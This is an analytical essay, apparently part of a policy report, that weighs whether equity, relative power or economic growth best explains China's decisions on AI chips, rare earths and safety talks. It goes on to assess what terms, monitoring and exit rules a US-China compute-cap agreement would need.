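Chemical weapons are a closer match for AI, since many of their ingredients have ordinary industrial uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the weapons for every member and sends inspectors into civilian factories. By the end of 2024 China had received 701 inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, and China's State Council Information Office says that no other member has received more. China accepted foreign inspectors in its industry under a treaty that didn't allow any rival to keep a lead. But it gave up much less than it would with AI, because chemical weapons were never likely to decide the balance of power with the United States.

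## Do China's decisions fit the equity reading or the relative-power reading?

China's decisions about AI chips, rare earths and safety talks are better evidence of its motives than its statements are, because some of those decisions required it to give up something it wanted. In 2025 and 2026, for example, Chinese officials kept out most of the American AI chips that Washington had agreed to sell, although Chinese companies were eager to buy them.

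### What each explanation predicts

On the equity reading, China wants fair room to grow, so it should be willing to accept limits on AI in exchange for chips, money or a later start date. It should also take chips when a richer country offers them.

On the relative-power reading, China wants to escape American pressure and improve its position against the United States. It would therefore demand parity or an end to export controls before discussing any limit. It would also avoid depending on American chips, even when Washington offers them, and look for ways to pressure the United States in return.

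A third explanation could be called the growth reading. China may simply want a richer economy and companies that can make advanced products, and it would want both even if the United States were a friend. If so, we would expect it to import foreign chips where Chinese ones can't do the job, keep them out where they would take customers from Huawei, and resist any limit that slows the economy.

The three explanations overlap a good deal. A subsidy for Huawei could help a late developer catch up, reduce American influence and create jobs. A decision is most informative when China gives up something it should want if one of the explanations is correct.

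### Chips and safety talks in Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) reports that the United States sent senior security officials and technical experts. China sent political officials, who refused to discuss AI safety unless Washington first lifted its controls on advanced chips, according to people familiar with the talks.

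That account is probably too strong. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists China's science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency and its internet regulator alongside the diplomats. Those bodies may have sent generalists, but the delegation included more than political officials. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) quotes the American summary, in which the two sides "exchanged perspectives" on AI safety and risk management. In its own summary, China accepted that AI carries risks but took "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure". China therefore did bring up the controls, whether or not it made lifting them a condition.

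Even if it did, the condition fits both main readings, because a late developer would ask for chips and so would a rival trying to end American restrictions. China's offer in return matters more. If the equity reading were right, China should have named a limit it would accept if it got the chips, but by these accounts it offered at most a conversation about safety. That makes the relative-power reading somewhat more likely.

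China hasn't always insisted on the condition. In November 2023, a year after the United States introduced its broad chip controls, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement by 28 countries on the risks of advanced AI. In November 2024, with the chip controls still in place, Biden and Xi agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) calls this agreement a significant breakthrough.

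Something similar happened in November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on rented chips that same week. China gave up little in these agreements, since none of them limited its chips or let foreigners into its data centres. China seems to hold back mainly on detailed technical cooperation, which could reveal how advanced its AI is.

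China also has a habit of breaking off talks over other disputes. American diplomats complain that it ended climate discussions in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then US House Speaker, had visited Taiwan. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, argued after the Geneva meeting that governments can't fully separate talks on AI from the rest of their relations. China's behaviour in Geneva may therefore have had less to do with AI than it seems. But chips are much more closely connected to AI safety than Taiwan is to the climate, so China's behaviour was probably more than a general protest.

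### The chips that China turned away

Nvidia designed the H20, a relatively weak AI chip, to comply with American export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. About two weeks later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" (Tang 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). Nvidia denied that anyone could control its chips remotely.

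Chinese authorities then sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Asia Times reports that officials also asked technology companies to explain why they needed H20s when Chinese chips were available.

The H200 has roughly six times the H20's performance. After the United States formally approved it for export in January 2026, Chinese customs authorities told their agents that it could not enter the country. Officials told companies not to buy it unless necessary and discussed exceptions for university research, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted*.

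Beijing eased this position in July. Companies could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why, but the total might be less than 200,000 (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). That same month, the American official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

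Sales picked up later. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter before it stopped shipping in November, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). At the January price of about $27,000 per H200, that would be roughly 89,000 chips. By May 2026, Washington had licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, all marked as not yet shipped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

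Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January, nearly three times as many as Nvidia had in stock, although Bessent attributed the low sales to "a paucity of orders". By October they were also trying to buy the RTX PRO 5500, a less powerful Nvidia card that needs no special licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent alone ordered more than three million of these cards, worth over $35 billion, and orders from all Chinese customers passed six million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

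Some of those orders are probably inflated, since Nvidia warned that buyers might get only 5–10% of what they asked for, and buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need. Even so, the companies clearly want American chips. The Chinese government restricted the H200, so the restrictions are evidence of its motives, not of what Chinese developers would choose.

### Why would Beijing refuse them?

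The restrictions count against the equity reading. If China's main complaint were that it lacked fair access to chips, it should have welcomed the H200. It could still have objected that Washington kept the best chips for Americans, but its foreign ministry didn't do so when Nvidia stopped shipping the H200. Yicai's *英伟达停止向中国供应H200芯片，外交部回应* (2026) reports that spokesperson Guo Jiakun said only that China had already explained its position many times. Xi was due to meet Trump the next day, which may explain why Guo was so brief.

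A supporter of the equity reading could answer that late developers often shut out imports while their own industries grow. The United States and Germany did this in the nineteenth century. On this view, a protected market for Huawei is part of China's room to grow. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the equity reading almost the same as the growth reading, because a government could protect Huawei without any belief about fairness.

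Whether growth or power better explains China's decisions is harder to judge. There is some direct evidence that Beijing fears dependence. When the regulator summoned Nvidia, it cited American lawmakers' call for tracking technology in exported chips. Two members of Congress, Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, had proposed this in a bill in May 2025. A government that expects its rival to track its chips, or even disable them, has the kind of fear that Fearon's test for relative gains requires. The especially strong guidance on government and security work also fits that fear.

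Other details fit the growth reading better. If Beijing saw American chips mainly as a security threat, it would have little reason to allow them in universities or to ask companies why they can't use a Chinese chip. Those rules make sense if the aim is to import only what Huawei can't yet replace. Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026) also describes the pressure to buy Chinese chips as part of an effort to boost the domestic industry. Beijing allowed more H200s in July because Chinese developers were short of computing power.

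The first H200 chips were delivered in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. If Beijing set that condition, it was protecting Huawei's home market more than China's independence, because Washington can cut off Chinese access to chips abroad more easily than to chips on the mainland.

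Two other explanations, offence and bargaining, have little to do with power or growth. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said on television that the aim of selling the H20 was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Notebookcheck reports that senior Chinese officials found the remarks "insulting" and that three agencies coordinated the response. Offence is hard to separate from fear of dependence here, since Lutnick had described dependence as the goal. Beijing may also have been bargaining, but Reuters' sources in January did not know whether it was seeking concessions from Washington, wanted a lasting ban or had not yet settled its rules.

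Whatever the reason, China gave up a lot of compute by refusing the chips. The 700,000 H200s that Nvidia had in stock at the start of the year would have added about 35% to the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in China. A government that expected the next year or two to decide the AI race would have taken them. Beijing accepted a wider gap now to build a stronger chip industry, so if it is thinking about relative power, it is thinking many years ahead. One possible reason, given in The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*, is that Chinese experts tend to see AI as a source of economic growth, more like nuclear power than a nuclear weapon.

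### Rare earths as a means of pressure

Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. Carmakers in other countries soon ran short of magnets.

On 9 October China went much further, announcing rules that would require foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to export some products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. China would also decide case by case whether to allow exports for making advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. The rules closely resembled the American chip controls, which also apply to products made in other countries. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. After meeting Xi in South Korea on 30 October, he suspended an American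 rule that would have extended export blacklists to thousands of subsidiaries, and China suspended its October rules for a year.

The equity reading doesn't explain this well. China applied the licences to buyers everywhere, including developing countries that had taken no action against it, although its AI diplomacy calls for stable supply chains open to all. The growth reading doesn't explain it well either, because the controls reduced Chinese exporters' sales and encouraged their customers to open mines elsewhere. That reading fits China's earlier export quotas on rare earths better. The World Trade Organization ruled in 2014 that China had designed those quotas to help its own industries, not to conserve a scarce resource as it claimed.

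The 2025 controls make most sense as a way to put pressure on Washington, which supports the relative-power reading. But China acted during a trade war that the United States had escalated, so it may have wanted mainly to defend itself against tariffs. A country can use pressure to get a better trade deal without caring which side gains more from it.

Rare earths also bear on China's refusal of Nvidia's chips. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Washington might loosen its chip controls in exchange for better access to rare earths, and in July the United States allowed H20 sales again. If that was part of a bargain, China turned away much of what it had won. All About Industries' *Nvidia's market share in China drops from 95 to 0 percent* gives a plausible reason: Washington loses an important source of pressure once China stops buying Nvidia chips. China, meanwhile, would still be able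 to put pressure on the United States by restricting rare earths.

### Subsidies for chips and free models

China began supporting its own chip industry well before the United States introduced broad controls in October 2022, so those controls can't have been the original reason. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan. The Made in China 2025 plan followed in May 2015. *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance* (Ren, 2025) describes the plan as a blueprint for making China an advanced manufacturing power.

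They probably made the effort larger. In May 2024 China set up a third phase of the fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), more than the first two phases combined. In August 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that Chinese cities were aiming for 70% self-sufficiency in AI chips (story listed by the Hoover Institution, 2025). Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026) notes that policymakers again prioritized AI and advanced chips at China's annual legislative meetings in March.

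All of this fits the growth and relative-power readings equally well, and a late developer would do it too. The United States, which was neither poor nor behind in AI, has also spent heavily on domestic chip factories since 2022. Subsidies are therefore weak evidence for any of the three explanations.

China's free AI models are just as hard to interpret. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run them. Ren, who teaches international politics at Fudan University, argues that this helps the Global South benefit from AI and breaks up a "winner-take-all" market. The benefit is real, since a company in Kenya can use DeepSeek's models without paying for them or asking permission.

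Chinese developers also have their own reasons to release models for free. A free model attracts users and outside programmers to a company that foreigners might not otherwise trust, and makes it harder for American companies to charge high prices. Meta, an American company, gave away its Llama models when it was behind OpenAI, and fairness to poor countries is unlikely to have been its main reason. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that publishing models was more a matter of culture than of business. He also said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

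Publishing weights can fit the relative-power reading, even though American companies and the American military can download the models too, because a country that is behind gives away less by publishing than the leader would. A better test would come if Chinese models took a clear lead. If Beijing then let developers keep publishing their best work, the equity reading would become more convincing. If it stopped them, that would support the relative-power reading, although a company might also stop on its own to make more money.

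### What Chinese experts and the public think

Few studies directly measure what Chinese officials want from AI limits, so most of the evidence comes from people who have spoken with them. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, an expert on nuclear negotiations, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a country that is technologically ahead. He said the "unequal treaties" foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century had made officials wary of deals that might slow the country's development or leave it permanently in second place.

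This memory combines the equity and relative-power readings. The treaties were unfair, and foreign powers could impose them because China was weak. An official reminded of them by an American proposal might sincerely call it both unjust and dangerous. But if Chinese officials associated a compute cap with those treaties, equal terms would probably matter more to them than aid or a later start date.

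Some Chinese experts support a slowdown. In April 2026 Xue Lan, the government adviser who later moderated the Hong Kong panel, and Yi Zeng, who heads Beijing's AI-safety institute, spoke at an event in the US Capitol. They called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down. Chinese diplomats have also raised the idea of a pause. Ryan Fedasiuk, who worked in the Biden administration, thinks such concerns are a performance meant "to make the Americans look bad". That may be true of some officials, but Xue expressed a similar worry in December to colleagues who disagreed.

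Unofficial meetings between Americans and Chinese are another, limited source of information. Camp and Bachman count eight series of such meetings on AI between 2022 and early 2024, only two of them focused on the safety of the most advanced systems. Most participants came from foreign policy or the military, so the Chinese views expressed there probably focus more on security than they would if more engineers and economists took part.

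Surveys of the Chinese public fit the growth reading best. In a 2024 Ipsos poll of 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos polled about 1,000 people in each of the two countries, and the Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. We also can't infer from optimism about AI whether people would accept a limit if the United States accepted one too.

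In *A Fair Share*, Carlsson, Kataria, Krupnick and colleagues (2013) asked members of the public in China and the United States how the world should divide the cost of cutting carbon dioxide emissions. Chinese respondents preferred a rule based on past emissions, and Americans preferred one based on current emissions. Respondents generally favoured the rule that would cost their own country least. They may have sincerely believed in the rules they chose, but people seem to find a principle more convincing when it helps them. The same could be true of Chinese officials who call for equal rights in AI.

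### Comparing the cases

The table sets the main decisions against the three explanations. The judgements are rough, especially for Geneva, where the accounts conflict.

| Decision | Equity | Relative power | Growth | Does it help to choose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying safety talks to chip controls, 2024 | Partly fits | Fits | Partly fits | A little, towards relative power |
| Agreeing to human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Fits | Fits | Fits | No, it fits all three |
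| Restricting H20 and H200 purchases, 2025–26 | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits | Yes, against equity |
| Rare-earth controls, 2025 | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits poorly | Yes, towards relative power |
| Subsidising domestic chips, since 2014 | Fits | Fits | Fits | No, it fits all three |
| Letting companies publish model weights | Fits | Fits | Fits | No, it fits all three |

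## What terms would each reading put into an agreement?

An American negotiator who thought China wanted fair treatment as a late developer would offer different terms from one who thought China feared American power. If the negotiator guessed wrong, the United States might give up chips and still fail to get China to sign, or it might offer a strictly equal limit to a government that mainly wanted room to grow.

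### Room to grow or an agreed ratio

If China mainly wants fairness, a compute cap should let it keep adding chips while the United States stops adding them, or should take effect later for China. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and later a fund to help pay for compliance. An AI agreement could delay China's limit, relax export controls, and help poorer countries with free models, training and data centres.

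Fairness alone doesn't determine each country's share, though. If the two countries divided the 16 million H100-equivalents assumed earlier, equal shares per country would give each 8 million. Equal shares per person would give China about 13 million and the United States about 3 million, because China has roughly four times as many people. In its 2023 initiative, China claims equal rights for countries whatever their size, which suggests equal shares per country, but in climate talks developing countries often argue from emissions per person.

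If China mainly fears American power, it would want parity, or at least a better ratio than it expects without a deal. The United States could provide parity by switching chips off. A cap of 2 million chips for each country would satisfy a Chinese government that cared only about the balance, but would disappoint one that wanted more computing power for its economy. Both countries would want to move together in small steps, with inspectors checking each step, and to be able to leave the agreement safely if the other side cheated.

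The table compares the main terms. The entries are interpretations of what each motive implies.

| Term | If China wants fairness | If China fears American power |
|---|---|---|
| Room for China to add chips | Essential | Welcome, but American cuts would also work |
| American chips for China | Valuable | Risky, because Washington could stop supplying them |
| Help for poorer countries | Valuable in itself | Useful mainly for winning allies |
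| A lasting American lead | Unfair | Acceptable if a race would go worse |
| Simultaneous steps | Unfair, because the richer country should go first | Safer than moving alone |
| Foreign inspectors | A cost that richer countries should help pay | Necessary, but they might learn secrets |
| A right to leave | Useful | Essential |
| Regular reviews | Useful | Useful |

Regular reviews, a right to leave and a narrower gap with the United States suit China on either reading. Simultaneous steps are harder to reconcile with the climate principle that richer countries go first. A weaker rival would also prefer the stronger side to go first, as China demands in nuclear talks, but it could accept simultaneous steps because they wouldn't leave it vulnerable.

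China could object to inspection whatever its motive. In September 2026 the Chinese commentator Li Yuhua compared the American call for a joint slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history that the host meant as a trap. If China refused, Washington could accuse it of neglecting AI safety. If it accepted, American standards for testing models and monitoring compute could become international rules that limited its room to catch up. This complaint concerns both fairness and security. Giving China an equal say in writing the standards would address part of it, and Washington would give up less that way than by offering chips.

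One compromise is to let China use more chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues suggest rewarding countries that join their agreement with access to AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. They also want tamper-resistant controls built into chips, which would allow more safe uses with fewer inspections. Chinese hospitals and factories could then run existing AI models on chips that nobody could easily use to train new ones. But until such controls exist, a country could expel the inspectors and start training on the same chips.

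### More Chinese chips, less warning

Critics of chip sales to China already object that the sales help it catch up. A security expert quoted in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* warns that they would also take scarce compute away from American companies. Extra chips would cause another problem under an agreement, because a country with more chips could gain faster from cheating.

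Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work, it advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying slows as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. In a simplified version of the model, the time it needs is:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

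Here G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. Suppose δ is 0.1 and copying at first contributes four times as much as the follower's own research. The follower then catches up in about 16 months, or 11 if its own research becomes twice as fast.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. In the main example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time, but only 1.0 if it is, because the other side resumes racing. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch most violations, but they must monitor more closely when the other side has less time to respond.

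Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause. With Gan's numbers, the agreement works only if the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, but the two countries would pay for only about 1.7 times as much. With equal compute, the agreement would therefore fail from the start unless monitoring became more than a third cheaper.

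The same problem can develop during a pause. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months even while both countries hold back from building better models. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, and the agreement stops working after about 19 months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, it lasts 25.5 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts almost 32 months.

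A ceiling on chip stocks could stop that decline by stopping compute growth, but letting China's stock grow would restart it. This is the sharpest conflict between the two sets of terms. Parity causes the same problem, so a deal that narrowed the gap for either reason would also need better inspection.

Gan's payoffs are illustrative, and the values given to survival and control aren't based on evidence, so the dates aren't forecasts. The result also depends on a temporary lead being worth something. In one run of the model, a cheating follower overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts and still reaches the most advanced level first. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating. Even so, extra chips would very likely make cheating faster.

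*AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a very different design, in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research would be public, and dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders. To keep such a close contest stable, the scenario relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", a name modelled on nuclear deterrence. Each country's fear of losing its data centres would replace the leader's lead as the source of stability. This deliberate parity could suit China on both readings, but the United States would have to choose to give up its lead.

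### Threatening to throttle China

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) start from a view close to the relative-power reading. They argue that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. They describe this as an exchange in their subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*.

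Throttling presumably means restricting the chips and rented compute that Chinese developers use, since Washington already controls much of both. In the earlier bargaining example, such a threat would change what China expects if talks fail. With a D/S of 0.1 (a small shared danger compared with the rivalry), no deal was possible, because the United States wanted a gap of at least 0.3 and China, which expected to catch up, would accept no more than 0.1. If the threat convinced China that the gap would be 0.3 without a deal, China would accept up to 0.4, and the two could agree.

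But American officials might believe their own threat too. If they came to expect a gap of 0.7, they would demand at least 0.6, and a deal would again be impossible. Throttling helps only if it raises China's forecast of the gap more than it raises America's.

The threat must also be conditional, because China has no reason to sign if the controls will stay in place whatever it does. A permanent gap of 0.3 would keep China in second place forever, which Goldstein and Salib say it will refuse. Washington would probably have to offer a gap that shrank over time and use the threat to get China to accept the larger gap in the early years. A fairness-minded Chinese government might also accept that schedule, but it would resent the threat.

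China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that American economic pressure on China has failed under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump partly because the two countries depend on each other. It notes that Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell all earned more revenue from China than from the United States. China also showed with its rare-earth controls that it could hurt American industry in return.

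Withholding chips is a weak threat if Beijing is already refusing them. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) criticized the Trump administration for offering China advanced chips for little in return, and said China didn't want them. That last point is truer of the government than of Chinese companies, which ordered millions of chips. Cutting off rented compute is a stronger threat, because Chinese developers were already using it.

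Washington carried out part of that threat in November 2026, when it restricted remote access without asking for an agreement in exchange. It could still offer to relax the rule. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy as a choice between trading the controls away and enforcing them strictly, and considers a middle path more likely than either. Throttling combines the two, which is difficult because Washington must enforce the controls well enough to worry Beijing and then give some of them up when Beijing signs.

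Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, rejects this kind of bargain. Thorbecke wants safety talks kept apart from the economic contest, because "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips." Otherwise, a quarrel over tariffs or chips could end cooperation on a danger both countries face. That happened in climate talks, which China suspended over Taiwan. But this separation works better for a hotline than for a compute cap, since nobody can negotiate the cap without discussing chips.

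A threat could also confirm existing suspicions among some people in China. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks might become another attempt to contain the country's technology. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American chip controls largely to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI by restricting hardware, and to the gradual choice of China as its main target. A cap would also restrict hardware, so Chinese officials could easily mistake a sincere proposal for more containment.

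### How would the cap end?

Countries may tolerate a limit on training compute for five years but fear being trapped by one with no end date. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines when countries should loosen or end such a limit. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign, that some countries with weaker AI industries stay outside, and that nobody can remotely shut down another country's chips. Members would then comply mainly to protect their reputations.

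Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when an agreement should end. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specifies exactly when its purpose has been achieved. Most set out how an unhappy member may leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for instance, let either side withdraw if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, and the United States did so in 2002.

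Finke judges each possible condition for relaxing a cap by four criteria. In order of importance, they are whether it reflects the real danger, whether it respects national sovereignty, whether everyone can verify it, and whether it has worked before. The trade-offs are awkward:

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Reflects the danger? | Easy to verify? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Poorly | Yes | Developers can prepare to race as soon as it arrives |
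| No serious AI incidents | Moderately | Yes | Someone who wants to keep the cap could cause one |
| A joint global AI project | Moderately | Yes | A country whose membership is required could block it |
| Enough progress on safety | Well | Moderately | Experts may disagree about what is enough |

Finke recommends combining a time limit with conditions for relaxing the cap. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI systems that escape control. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end.

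This plan is aimed more at safety than at the balance between the United States and China, and none of Finke's conditions depends on how far behind China is. A Chinese government that wanted fairness might ask for the limit to rise as poorer countries caught up, while one that feared American power might ask for a review whenever the ratio changed. The five-year deadline would strengthen whichever country expected to do better in a renewed race, because it could reject every proposed condition and wait for the cap to lapse.

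Any member could also leave early with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement suddenly got enough chips to compete, members would have time to respond before it could use them. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

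On the relative-power reading, China and the United States would want an exit mainly because of each other, so fewer countries would probably sign if the clause were removed. But four months is a long time to wait after discovering that a rival has cheated. If the leader had to wait that long before restarting, Gan's example would stop working after about four months instead of 19. The agreement would need a faster remedy for violations, such as a right to resume training as soon as inspectors confirm the violation, so that nobody could use a false accusation as an excuse.

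### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The agreements the United States and China reached in 2026 contain almost none of these terms. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, both governments said they would create a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. China's one-page statement gave few details.

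*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and that American officials had announced plans for the incident line before it began. Officials had therefore probably settled the plans for the line before the leaders approved them.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US-China dialogue on AI should guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. The channel would also let them alert each other directly to serious incidents.

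Ten days later, after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent announced the understanding on military AI, but his description leaves its scope unclear. AsiaOne quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

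Neither agreement limits the number of chips a country may own or the size of the models it may train. A country could obey the rule on human involvement and still have ten times as much compute as the other. Each government would also decide for itself which incidents to report.

### Did they choose what leaves the balance alone?

Sceptics can point to what American officials said. The Straits Times reports that when Trump and Xi agreed on the alert system in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In November, Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He presented the understanding as compatible with keeping the lead, and so far it is, because it does not reduce that lead.

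There is less evidence about China's reasons. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that at Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back. Xi's appeal could mean that China would have gone further. But he risked little by making it, since he could expect Trump to refuse.

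The agreements include no chips for China, no later start date and no help for poorer countries. That fits a relationship in which both governments care most about security. But neither government has published a record of the talks, so China may have wanted those terms and Washington may have refused them.

A simpler explanation is that governments start with what is easy. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first agreements limiting nuclear arsenals in 1972. The hotline was useful even though it removed no missiles. But nine years is a long time in AI, and the hotline didn't by itself lead to the later agreements.

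Hopeful observers see the talks as a foundation. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier During September AI Dialogue* (2026), the Center for American Progress had hoped for more, including a way to define urgent safety concerns and share research. Thorbecke would consider the talks a success if each side learned what the other feared and what the other was doing about it.

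*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that, as a more useful next step, the two countries should tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their internal AI systems have become. This would prepare for inspections and help each country judge whether the other was close to building something dangerous.

Sharing that information would not change the balance of chips, but it could make a later agreement on a cap possible. In the bargaining example, a cap required a D/S of at least 0.2, which is half the difference between the two countries' forecasts of the gap. If better information brought the forecasts to 0.3 and 0.2, a D/S of 0.05 would be enough.

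The United States and China would first have to share information that they have reasons to hide. If an American company reported that its newest model had escaped a test, it would also be telling Beijing roughly what that model could do. China might hesitate to reveal its data centres for the same reason it keeps its nuclear forces secret. The first serious incident after the channel opens will reveal more about its value than either summit statement.
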